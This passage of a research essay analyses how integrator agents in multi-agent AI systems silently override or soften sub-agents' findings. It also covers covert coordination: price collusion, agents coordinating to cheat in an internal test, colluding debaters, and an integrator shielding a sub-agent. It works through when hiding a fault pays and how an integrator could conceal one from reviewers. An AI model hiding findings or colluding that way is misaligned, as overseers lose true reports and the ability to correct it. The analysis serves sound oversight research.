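The company split the review to keep a million tokens of evidence out of one agent's context window, but the decisive part of that evidence can be much smaller. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens in one set of legal problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6%, with no further gain at 256. Twenty messages of 128 tokens take up less than a tenth of the space of the twenty payment reports. Each agent in that test held only one decisive fact, so a complicated module would need more room, but a 1,500-token report can hold a verdict and the test results behind it.

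Sending everything can also do harm. In a set of tax problems, some agents had source documents but no decisive fact, and they sent messages along with the rest. Removing their messages raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%, with the useful messages unchanged. The objection therefore holds for unfiltered evidence.

The harder problem is choosing what to send. Narrow questions from the integrator limit what sub-agents report. In financial problems where one agent held nearly all the decisive facts, that agent almost always got to speak, but the coordinator's question often covered only part of what it knew. The extra loss in these cases was no longer statistically significant when Park and colleagues replaced the question with an open invitation to contribute, or named the topics on which the agent had evidence and asked it to report on each. In the payment review, "What did you find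 that bears on release?" is probably a better question than "Do the tests pass?"

An integrator could save space by opening the full records only where verdicts conflict. That would work for A, B and C, because their disagreement about the log points to the tests that matter, but it would fail in a hidden profile, where everyone agrees and nothing prompts the integrator to look. Each report therefore needs to include the facts that count against its own verdict, which agents may not supply unprompted. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to share evidence for their answer and withhold evidence against it. Neither they nor Park and colleagues tested a report format that requires agents to include contrary facts.

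Even an integrator with all the evidence will overrule a sub-agent when two of them disagree. It may confirm that the log entry B reported missing is in fact missing, judge that this affects one refund in a million, and recommend release despite B's objection. Another integrator could reasonably overrule A instead and recommend against release.

Overruling a reviewer is therefore unavoidable, but the integrator can still report the overruled judgment, because the impossibility theorem limits only which judgments a merged answer can endorse. The log can't be both complete and incomplete, but the answer can truthfully say that A and C found it complete and that B found a refund missing. The integrator can recommend release, report B's objection, and explain why the integrator judged the fault too rare to delay the release. This takes a sentence or two and lets the manager see the decision and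 disagree with it.

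## When the integrator silently overrides a sub-agent

An integrator silently overrides a reviewer when the final result contradicts or replaces a finding in the reviewer's report and the integrator doesn't disclose this in the result. If the integrator discloses the override, the manager can disagree with it.

Suppose the refund sub-agent reports the double refund and calls it a reason to delay the release. If the page then reads "No blocking issues", the integrator has silently overridden the sub-agent. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the report with the page, without knowing how the integrator reached its conclusion. Synthesis loss can produce the same page, because an integrator that no longer has the refund finding may also write "No blocking issues".

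### Hard cases

The definition also covers cases where the sub-agent is wrong. Suppose the integrator reads the ledger's code, sees that it rejects a second payment with the same refund number, and concludes that the double refund can't happen. It writes "No blocking issues", and it is correct. This is still a silent override, because the manager would get the same page from an integrator that dismissed the report without checking it. One more sentence would make it an open correction: "The refund reviewer reported a possible double payment, but the ledger rejects the duplicate." An engineer who knows that the company switches off the ledger's check during maintenance could then object.

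A softened warning is harder to classify. The sub-agent reported that a retry can pay a customer twice, and the integrator wrote that "refund handling on poor connections could be more robust". The two sentences don't contradict each other, but a manager would delay a release over the first and probably not over the second. A rewording should count as an override if it would lead the reader to act differently than the original finding would. Ordinary shortening doesn't have that effect. Some cases will be borderline, such as writing "possible" where the sub-agent wrote "likely".

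The integrator may also repeat a request until a different answer comes back. Asking again is often ordinary checking. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system for analysing public data whose orchestrator repeats a step after a temporary failure and re-examines earlier stages if a mismatch persists. Repetition becomes a problem when the decision to stop depends on which answer arrives. Suppose the refund fault is real and the sub-agent finds it in 80% of attempts, independently each time. A single request then produces a clean report 20% of the time. An integrator that keeps asking until it gets a clean report, up to five times, will get one with probability

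1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

The page then agrees with the latest report, so someone comparing the two would find nothing wrong. But the integrator has silently overridden the earlier reports if the page omits them and nothing has shown them to be mistaken. A manager who read "four of five reviews found a double payment" would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

With a vote, nobody may have weighed the losing view. If five agents review the refund module and four find it safe, the rule returns "safe" and drops the fifth agent's finding. The override is silent if the manager's page gives only the winning answer. If the page adds "four to one", the manager can see that a reviewer disagreed, and if it also includes the fifth agent's finding, the manager can see why. A vote also leaves researchers no reasoning to examine, so a voting system may have fewer recorded overrides than a system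 that writes out its reasons, even if it discards just as many correct findings.

### An orchestrator that sends others to search

The most direct evidence on how orchestrators treat correct reports from sub-agents comes from *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, November 2026). The paper compares a single agent that searches the web itself with an orchestrator that has no web access and sends sub-agents to search. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model on four datasets, which cover book release years, the ages at which people received Nobel prizes, countries' economic growth rates, and product launch years.

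Most questions asked for several independent facts. An orchestrator could therefore give each fact to a different sub-agent and only had to put the answers together. The sub-agents ran on the same model as the orchestrator, and the orchestrator saw their final answers but not the web pages they had read. Some of the facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the point after which a model has seen no training text, and others from after it. The table gives the share of facts that each arrangement got right, averaged over models and datasets:

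| | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Orchestrator that may delegate or answer by itself | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation made no difference on average for older facts, but it lowered scores on newer ones by an average of nine percentage points. More than a third of that drop came from GPT-5 on growth rates from after the cutoff, where its score fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons. All four models are also more than a year old.

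Many of the errors seem to have occurred before the orchestrator had a correct sub-agent report to override. Orchestrators often added details to a request, and for unfamiliar subjects these were usually wrong. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 sent its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title by Lord Huron. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. The user got a wrong answer, but the orchestrator didn't override anything, because the sub-agent had made no finding about the novel. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones.

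In another run, the orchestrator asked for a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The sub-agent found evidence of the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that year on. A more skeptical orchestrator might have asked for the source of the year.

Sub-agents also failed to report when they couldn't open a page. Websites refused access on 17% of page visits under forced delegation and 13% with a single agent. A single agent encounters the refusal directly and can look elsewhere, but an orchestrator finds out only if the sub-agent reports it. In one case, an orchestrator told its sub-agent to take growth figures from the World Bank's website. The sub-agent couldn't open the page and didn't say so, and the orchestrator sent further requests that failed for the same reason. On facts where a website had refused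 access, single agents were still right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation. An instruction to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 0.35 to 0.44, but gpt-oss's fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

In the clearest override in the study, the sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator, running on gpt-oss, wrote "Subagent is wrong" and chose 2022, the date it had from memory.

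Orchestrators openly questioned or rejected only 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% about newer ones. They far more often delegated the same task again despite having a correct answer, in 6.4% of cases for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones.

Challenges also picked out mistakes better than re-delegation did. Orchestrators challenged 2.6% of all answers, right and wrong, before the cutoff and 3.2% after it, so most challenges were directed at wrong answers. They re-delegated 6.6% of all answers before the cutoff and 8.6% after it, almost exactly the rates for correct answers, so re-delegation was hardly a sign that the first answer was wrong.

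None of these percentages measures how often orchestrators silently override sub-agents. A language model identified challenges from what the orchestrator wrote immediately after receiving the answers, not from what the user read at the end. An orchestrator that expressed doubt but used the answer anyway was therefore counted as challenging it, while one that expressed no doubt at that point but changed the answer later was not. Stojanovska and colleagues also don't report how often a second request led an orchestrator to drop a correct first answer, so the effect of re-delegation on accuracy is unknown.

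### A synthesiser among doctors

Several specialists can study the same medical scan and disagree, so an integrator has more to overrule than it would with a book's release year. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedAgentAudit, an audit of six systems whose agents play doctors. The systems answered multiple-choice questions drawn from medical exams, research abstracts and medical images. Each system answered 100 questions for each of 24 dataset-model pairings, for a total of 14,400 cases. A separate model read their work at fixed steps and flagged ten kinds of failure without intervening.

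Five of the six systems have a central agent that writes a synthesis or makes the final decision. In two of them, the doctors can read a draft synthesis and object, which may start another round. Most of these results therefore concern a single integrator working within a group discussion. The sixth system, ReConcile, has no such agent and takes a vote weighted by each agent's stated confidence. Zhu, Gu and colleagues left it out of their count of suppressed minority views because a vote leaves no explanation to examine.

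The most frequent failure in the combining step was authority bias, which the audit flagged in 28.76% of cases. The deciding agent accepts a view because of the speaker's role, or because the text is long and full of jargon, without checking it against the case. In one example, two specialist agents re-examined a pelvic CT scan and still chose answer A, but the synthesiser chose B, the answer from the agent labelled "Radiology". All the agents in a system ran on the same model and the label was only a word in a prompt, so the radiology agent had no training that the others lacked.

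Authority bias became more common with each round of synthesis, rising from 35.30% in the first to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. Zhu, Gu and colleagues think synthesisers increasingly treat earlier discussion as if someone had already checked it. They may be right, but the figures don't isolate this effect. These systems go on to another round when their agents haven't agreed, so later rounds contain more contentious cases. Some of the rise would probably appear even if synthesisers behaved the same way in every round.

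The audit found that an incorrect majority had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. In one case, an agent in a radiology role noticed enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the synthesis kept the reading of the two agents that had called them normal. Suppression, as the researchers define it, also means that the final decision leaves out the correct view and the evidence for it, so it is close to a mistaken silent override. Authority bias instead describes how the synthesiser chose, and that choice may be correct and openly explained.

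The 5.11% is a share of all audited cases, including those where everyone agreed or the minority was wrong. When there is a correct minority, the chance that a synthesiser suppresses it must therefore be higher, though the published figures don't show by how much. Suppression also rose from under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third.

The audit also includes a medical example of a softened warning. Three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules to judge how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a variation in terminology. A doctor who read the result would have seen three specialists in agreement, with no hint that at least one had used the wrong rule.

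All these rates are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the auditor's flags and 200 cases it had cleared. They disagreed with 48 of the flags and found 6 failures among the cleared cases. This suggests that the auditor was somewhat too strict, but the check covered all ten kinds of failure together, so it can't be used to correct the rate for any one of them.

### When the group does the overriding

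A correct finding can also disappear before any integrator sees it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examined group debate. Teams of three, five or seven agents answered a question independently and then debated it, usually for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator picked an answer. In some runs, a supervisor asked the agents questions along the way and could make the final decision.

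The researchers counted the debates in which an agent outside the initial majority had the right answer at the start. Sometimes the group ended up with the wrong answer anyway, and sometimes the correct minority prevailed:

| Agents | Correct minority suppressed | Correct minority prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.37% | 7.87% |
| 5 | 14.67% | 4.11% |
| 7 | 17.70% | 2.50% |

Groups of three agents suppressed about three correct minorities for every two that prevailed, while groups of seven suppressed seven for every one. Correct minorities prevailed only a third as often in the larger groups. A larger team is more likely to contain a correct dissenter, which could explain a rise in suppression but should also have given correct minorities more chances to prevail. In a separate comparison on matched questions, going from three agents to seven also increased suppression but did not significantly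 change the overall failure rate.

The effect depended heavily on the subject. Groups suppressed a correct minority in 28.75% of debates about ethics but only 1.77% of those about medical questions. All the debating agents ran on open-weight models, several of them small, so the newest models may be better at resisting a majority.

Pitre and colleagues then looked at 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They found premature consensus in about 60% of them, while a moderator, supervisor or final synthesis step chose badly from the available answers in only about 7%. A debate could have several faults. In 153 debates, about 5%, the agents appeared to agree although they had never resolved a real conflict. An integrator that received only the final answers from such a debate would have no dissent to report. A company that lets its reviewers talk to each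 other should therefore save their first answers.

These studies can't be ranked by their headline figures, which measure different events with different denominators. The 0.2% to 0.3% is a share of correct reports, from tests with a single orchestrator. The 5.11% is a share of all medical cases, mostly in systems with a central synthesiser. The 11% to 18% is a share of all debates, where the group itself usually settled the answer. Together, the studies still suggest that correct findings are more at risk when agents answer the same question and push towards agreement than when an orchestrator collects separate facts.

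### Why an integrator might do it

An integrator may override a sub-agent's correct finding because it relies on its own memory over the report, or because it defers to a role or a majority. It may also do so because its training rewarded smooth answers, or because it is pursuing an aim of its own. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the evidence so far does little to distinguish them.

Memory best explains why the orchestrator rejected the date of *A Gathering of Shadows*, since it named the year it remembered. Memory is less certain as a general explanation. If it were the main cause, orchestrators should challenge correct answers mostly on subjects they have some memory of. Without web search, the models got 53% of older facts right and 1% of newer ones, yet orchestrators challenged 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% of those about newer ones. The difference is in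 the expected direction but too small to settle the question. A better test would give an integrator equally well-supported reports on facts that it remembers correctly, remembers wrongly or has no memory of.

An orchestrator's memory can also cause errors before any sub-agent has reported. Orchestrators that were free to choose whether to delegate answered 21% of items without asking a sub-agent. In one of these cases, gpt-oss dated a 2018 novel to 2021, but it found the correct year when it had to delegate.

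The synthesiser didn't defer to the same side in the pelvic scan and ventricle cases. In one it sided with the radiologist against the majority, and in the other it did the reverse. The audit's evidence of deference is indirect, because it comes from what the synthesiser wrote. Researchers could test for deference directly by swapping the role labels, keeping the medical arguments the same, and checking whether the answer changes with the labels.

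An integrator that knows only the vote count should usually follow the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of three-way votes after debate, found that 39.1% of samples split two to one and that the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. An integrator that also has the evidence is at fault if it doesn't look at it.

In a debate, an agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded or may have given in. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tried to tell which by reading the agents' activations, the internal numerical states from which a model produces text. Agents that yielded to the majority still represented their original premise. This is indirect evidence about what an agent "privately" holds, and it concerns debaters rather than integrators, but the technique could in principle show whether a synthesiser that follows "Radiology" has accepted the argument. Other evidence suggests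 that some agents do change their minds. Mansuri and colleagues, who estimated private opinions from conversation logs, found that agents were more likely to adopt the answer they had voiced when they reasoned before answering, and that discussion was more useful with reasoning turned off.

Rewarding an integrator for smooth answers would lead it to record doubts in its working notes but leave them out of the final text. Yang and colleagues saw roughly this with faulty tools, where models often noticed a conflict but rarely warned the user. But an instruction to be brief could have the same effect, as could a sincere judgement that the doubt didn't matter. None of the three main studies here examined how the models were trained. To isolate the effect of reward, a developer could train two copies of an integrator and reward only one for reporting disagreements.

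The three studies provide no evidence of a deliberate aim, but they weren't designed to find one. A single deliberate override looks the same as a mistake, but a long series might reveal an aim. Faulty memories should produce errors in both directions, whereas an integrator aiming to get the payment system released would overrule warnings and leave clean reports alone. Even that pattern could be innocent, since the integrator might have learned from past reviews that warnings usually turn out to be false alarms. A stronger test would change which result serves the suspected aim and check whether the overrides change direction too.

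### Correcting in the open

Forbidding overrides would stop an integrator from correcting bad reports. Stojanovska and colleagues considered telling orchestrators to accept every answer, but pointed out that sub-agents make mistakes too, for example when several books share a title. Accepting false reports may well be the more common fault, given how often models repeated planted claims in Yang and colleagues' tests.

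Researchers who design aggregation methods generally want the integrator to use judgement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets two goals for an aggregation rule. The rule should not prefer an answer just because many agents gave it, and it should be able to recover a correct answer when correlated errors have left it in the minority. The grading guide for SwarmBench, by Gao and colleagues, likewise credits an orchestrator that compares its helpers' outputs instead of trusting one blindly.

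Knowing when to override sub-agents is difficult. *Minority Sentinel* trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn a majority, using features such as how the agents' answers had changed during the debate. Its overrides were right 39 times and wrong 9 times, and overall accuracy rose by 1.71 percentage points. Perfect judgement about when to side with the minority would have added 10 points. When a language model made the decision instead, accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

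An integrator can't rely on the agents' stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, average confidence rose by about 10 points when the final answer was wrong and by about 6 when it was right. It ended at 89% for wrong answers and 93% for right ones.

An integrator must overrule some reports and will sometimes be wrong, so it should overrule them openly. It can still give the answer it thinks is correct, and the manager gets a chance to catch a bad correction. If the page gives the ledger's check as the reason for dismissing the double refund, an engineer can test that check before any customer receives a second payment.

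An override is proper when the integrator has a reason that bears on the finding itself, such as a line of code or a test result, and gives that reason to the reader. "I remember it differently" is a weak reason. So is "most reviewers disagreed" if, for example, the finding is about a lost connection and those reviewers never tested one. An integrator that must state its reason can still use a weak one, but the reader can then see that the reason is weak.

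An integrator that is open about its disagreements can also meet two developer goals that seem to conflict. The faithfulness score in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, by Zhu and colleagues, rewards an orchestrator for sticking to its sub-agents' outputs, while SwarmBench's graders reward it for questioning them. An integrator does both when it states a finding correctly and then explains why it disagrees.

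The extra text need not be long. If the integrator challenged reports at the rate in *Lost in Delegation*, about 3%, a page based on twenty reports would contain fewer than one disagreement on average. Listing repeated requests, at 7% to 9%, would add one or two items. Code reviews may produce more disputes than questions about books do, but the rate would have to be several times higher before the disputes took up too much of the page.

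Zhu, Gu and colleagues want doctors to see how the agents voted, why some dissented and which contradictions remain. None of the three studies tested whether people decide better with this information. A manager who finds objections on every page may stop reading them, or block a sound release because of a weak objection. The integrator could list only the objections that might change the decision, but it would again be deciding which ones matter.

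The disclosure can also mislead if the integrator paraphrases the objection in softer words, so it should quote the sub-agent's sentence. Disclosure still depends on the integrator's cooperation. An integrator that has lost a finding can't disclose that it overruled that finding, and one whose goal is to get the release out has a reason not to disclose the objection.

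## How agents could coordinate covertly around the merge

Covert coordination is joint behaviour by agents that is hidden from their overseers and serves an aim the overseers did not set. During a merge, hiding it may take no effort, since the manager sees only one page. If the integrator leaves out an objection, the sub-agent that raised it or a reviewer that has read the original reports may still tell the manager. If those agents go along with the omission, the manager has no other source that would reveal it.

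### What counts as covert coordination

Agents can produce the same suspicious pattern in several ways, and only some of them are covert coordination:

| Example | Does one agent's behaviour depend on the other's? | Do they exchange messages? | Does it serve an aim the company did not set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted cooperation: two reviewers share a test log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlated errors: two copies of a model overlook the same fault | No | No | No |
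| Parallel behaviour: two reviewers pass weak modules because training rewarded each of them for passing modules | No | No | Yes |
| Tacit collusion: each reviewer keeps its reports vague as long as the other does | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explicit collusion: two reviewers agree to hide a fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tacit and explicit collusion count as covert coordination if the company can't see them, because only they involve agents acting jointly toward an aim the company didn't set. A manager who has only the reports can't tell collusion from parallel behaviour, but an experimenter can do so by changing what one agent does and checking whether the other responds.

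*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion, defined as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as a class of risk. In economics, collusion usually involves rivals who ought to compete, such as firms that fix prices. AI agents may not be rivals at all, because they can share an aim that their overseers would reject. The distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may also not apply to agents that communicate very differently from humans. It can be hard to attribute intent to a simple system, so *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

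Agents that should provide separate evidence may fail to do so because they coordinate, or because they share a model, a prompt or a source. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls this a loss of independence and notes that its causes are hard to tell apart. The loss to oversight is much the same whatever the agents intend, but the remedies differ. Using a different model may remove a shared blind spot, but it won't necessarily stop two agents from giving the same false report if both benefit from it.

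### Matching prices without a message

In August 2026, Anthropic published a pricing experiment in which agents coordinated without being told to. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. The experiment used a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. In the textbook version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so in a single round each seller gains by undercutting the others until the price is close to cost.

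Repeated rounds can make undercutting less profitable than keeping prices high. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per item, all charge 15, and split 100 sales a round equally, so each earns 125 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes all 100 sales and earns 499, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others respond with a price war. Four rounds at the high price earn it 500, so undercutting doesn't pay if the sellers expect to meet at least four times.

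When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

Removing messages is therefore not enough to stop agents from coordinating if they can see what the others do. The result is weaker evidence of a joint plan, because similar agents with the same costs and goal might choose the same price independently. Anthropic itself presents the experiment among other examples of agents acting alike. Matching prices also aren't necessarily high, since fierce competitors end up at the same price too. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion in both versions of the experiment but gives no price levels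 for the version without messages.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar agents that cared about future profits held prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, though a difference in model size alone did not. When a model with 14 billion parameters competed against one with 32 billion, the larger one anchored the price and the smaller one followed.

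Reviewers in the payment system set no prices, and if all messages go through the integrator, they can't see one another's reports. They could still adjust to anything they can all read, such as a shared forum or the merged page from the last release. If past pages show that clean reports never lead to follow-up questions, reviewers might gradually start to file more clean reports without contacting one another.

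### Sub-agents that agree on a false report

Suppose the company assigns five reviewers to the refund module and three of them agree to call it safe. (With only one reviewer per module, no agreement would be necessary.)

An integrator that handles every message makes such an agreement harder to reach, because the three reviewers can't agree on a story directly and the integrator can question each one separately. But if they still arrive at the same story, for instance because they are copies of one model with the same aim, they only have to convince the integrator. The two honest reviewers never see the false reports, so they can't dispute them.

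In the debates Liu and colleagues ran, honest agents saw the false answers. When three of the five gpt-4o agents were instructed to promote the same wrong answer, 28.30% of the final answers that had been correct without the attack became wrong, which works out to 15 of 53. Yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer changed to a wrong one, probably 3 of 92.

The counts partly support the conclusion that the damage happens at aggregation, where the orchestrator got the answer wrong even though the honest agents mostly kept their answers. If only three honest answers went from right to wrong, those switches can explain at most three of the fifteen lost questions.

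However, an honest agent can stop supporting the right answer without adopting the wrong one. In one debate, the agents had to name the film ranked first in a table of worldwide box-office takings. The two honest agents correctly answered *Avatar*, and the three colluding agents answered *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, neither honest agent still supported *Avatar*. One called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the majority.

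In another run on this question, the same orchestrator sided with the honest agents against a majority. The three compromised agents had no common target but all ended up with *Titanic*, while the honest agents kept *Avatar* and gave their evidence. So the loss in the colluding run seems to have required both the doubt created by the debate and the orchestrator's later reliance on agreement. Researchers could separate these two factors by giving the orchestrator the honest agents' first answers instead of their revised ones, but Liu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

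Three colluding agents flipped fifteen answers, while three agents giving wrong answers independently flipped six (11.32%). Some of that gap may be noise, because a single malicious agent, which has nobody to collude with, flipped 14.81% of answers under the colluding instructions and 7.55% under the independent ones, a difference of about four questions. Collusion probably does cause extra harm, but how much is uncertain.

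Colluding agents flipped far fewer answers when the system ran on newer models. Three colluders flipped 6.90% of answers when every agent ran on GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. Because the whole system changed model at once, the improvement could come from a more careful orchestrator, steadier honest agents, or colluders that followed their malicious instructions less well.

### An integrator and a sub-agent that shield each other

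Suppose the integrator forgot to ask for a test of lost connections, and the refund reviewer noticed the omission but didn't run the test. Both would look better if the page said "refunds fully reviewed".

The integrator's central position makes this kind of pact easy. The integrator already has a private line to every sub-agent, decides what the others see, and writes the account that the manager reads. Because every message goes through the integrator, two sub-agents can't make a deal without it. This reduces the number of side channels but gives the integrator control of all of them. An honest integrator can notice when two reports share a suspicious phrase, but if the integrator is dishonest, a sub-agent that refuses to take part has nobody else to tell.

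The integrator can often hide a fault by itself, by silently overriding the sub-agent's report. It needs the sub-agent to leave the fault out of that report only if somebody might compare the page with the original. Keeping the original reports where the integrator can't change them therefore means that hiding a fault takes two agents instead of one.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a coalition gains from including a powerful member. In one of their simulated tasks, agents managed hospital departments and a provisioner controlled the shared resources. The researchers instructed some agents to favour their own coalition while keeping the overall result normal. They measured success by regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best it could have achieved with a different choice, given what the others did. Regret was only 0.02 to 0.08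 in coalitions that included the provisioner, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 in coalitions of ordinary departments. The overall result stayed close to normal in both cases, so someone who checked only the total would have missed the collusion. An integrator, like the provisioner, decides what others have to work with, though it mainly controls information rather than resources.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two agents in a cooperative task a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves, and repeated this with 19 models. The pair gained an advantage over the other agents with 11 of the models, compared with 15 when the pair was told to maximise its joint reward.

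An advantage in 11 of 19 models is not strong evidence that the channel helped the pair. If the channel made no difference, chance would still give the pair an advantage in about half the models, and in 11 or more of them about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate. In a published message from the uninstructed version, one agent suggests splitting up the tasks to avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would.

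### An integrator and its reviewer

The company could add an AI reviewer that checks the page against the twenty reports. If the reviewer approves a page that omits the double refund, the manager may be worse off than without a reviewer, because the approval makes the page look safer than it is.

If the reviewer gets its material from the integrator, the integrator can withhold the refund report, and the reviewer will approve the page in good faith. The company can prevent this by sending the reports directly to the reviewer and the reviewer's verdict directly to the manager. The integrator can then hide the fault only if the reviewer misses it or chooses not to report it.

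This weakness affects more than payment reviews. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising safety methods, including some in which one AI system helps people oversee another, rely on the systems not cooperating with each other. These methods may fail if the systems learn to collude unnoticed. A second integrator that is supposed to be independent could fail for the same reason.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends running the checker on a different model from the agent it checks. This reduces collusion between copies and self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. The pricing results suggest that a larger or smaller version of the same model may not be different enough.

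*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) borrows two further measures from human institutions. The first separates oversight from operation, so that the team tuning the agents for performance doesn't also set the threshold for detecting collusion. The second rotates the agents' partners and overseers, which makes a stable arrangement harder to maintain. Rotation does little against two agents that would favour the same outcome whoever they were paired with.

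### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Economists have long studied when a supervisor will cover for the person they supervise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The agent knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the principal sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can work less, produce only what bad conditions would have allowed, and claim that conditions were bad.

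The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide evidence by claiming to have found nothing, but it can't forge any. The agent is happy for the principal to learn that conditions were bad. But the agent would lose its easy profit if the principal saw evidence that conditions were good, so it has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide that evidence.

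Let B be what the agent gains if the finding stays hidden, and let w be the supervisor's reward for reporting it. Secret payments are risky and inconvenient, so later versions of the model often assume that only a fraction k of a bribe's value reaches the supervisor. The agent can offer at most B, which is worth kB to the supervisor. Hiding the finding can pay for both of them if

kB > w

and reporting is at least as good for the supervisor if w ≥ kB.

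Suppose a building contractor gains B = 10,000 if an inspector hides a fault, and k is 0.6. The owner has to offer the inspector at least kB = 6,000 for reporting it. If inspectors find such faults in 5% of jobs, this costs the owner an average of 300 per job. The owner could pay less by reducing B, for example by making less of the contractor's pay depend on the inspection, or by reducing k through tighter control of payments. Tirole showed that within his model the principal (here, the owner) loses nothing by choosing a contract that removes the incentive to collude. The threat of collusion still costs the principal money, because the principal has to pay for honest reporting.

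The supervisor can also agree in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor that takes a payment upfront and stops monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this deal if monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. In the payment review, the equivalent is an integrator that deliberately never asks about lost connections.

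### What could take the place of a bribe

In the payment review, the company is the principal, the integrator is the supervisor and the refund reviewer is the agent. When an AI reviewer checks the page, that AI reviewer is the supervisor and the integrator is the agent. Some of Tirole's assumptions fit these cases better than others.

The model assumes that the agent gains some benefit, B, from hiding the finding. An AI agent might gain from this if its training rewarded passing modules or finishing quickly. If training rewarded only accurate findings, B could be close to zero. Developers therefore have more influence over B than an employer has over what an employee wants, although training doesn't always produce the aims developers intended.

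It also assumes that the supervisor can't forge evidence. That holds when the evidence is a test that anyone can rerun, but a language model can easily write that a fault "may" exist. If the company rewarded every reported fault, an integrator could earn the reward by inventing faults, so the reward would have to depend on confirmed ones.

The assumption about payment fits AI agents worst, since they usually have no money to offer each other. An integrator could instead offer a sub-agent more computing budget or a favourable account of its work. It could also promise a later favour, but a sub-agent that stops running after its report couldn't receive it.

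Agents may not need a payment at all. If training gives the whole team the same reward when a release goes ahead, every member gains from a clean page. Agents may also share an aim. And copies of one model might cooperate because of their similarity: Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory in which an agent expects a similar agent to choose as it does, and so cooperates in the expectation that the other will too. In all these cases the supervisor gains something directly from hiding the finding. If that gain is b, hiding can pay when

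kB + b > w

Blocking secret payments reduces k to zero but leaves b unchanged.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI helped one another without a conventional reward. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during an internal cybersecurity test, but they found a way to communicate, and many then worked together on ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents risked failing their own task to produce information for what they called the "collective". Other agents acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. Agents joined partly because they expected the shared research to be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

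Tirole also assumes that the supervisor and agent keep their secret bargain, but today's AI agents often don't. Nakamura and colleagues found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often didn't carry out the plan. More capable agents may be better at following through.

Finally, the model assumes that the supervisor responds to the reward. An inspector knows about the 6,000 when deciding whether to report a fault, but a deployed integrator receives no wage, and any reward that shaped its behaviour came during training. Developers could train it on reviews with known faults and reward it for disclosing them, but they would still have to check whether it does the same in real reviews. For AI systems, the model is therefore more useful for identifying the findings most at risk, which are those that count against the supervised agent, than for calculating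 the reward that would protect them.

### What has happened without instructions

In the MADBench debates and the hospital coalitions, researchers instructed the agents to collude. Those experiments measure how much harm colluding agents can do, but not how likely agents are to collude on their own. In Anthropic's pricing game, nobody told the agents to collude, though the goal of maximising profit gave them a motive. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to work together either, but they did so in an internal test, not in a product customers were using.

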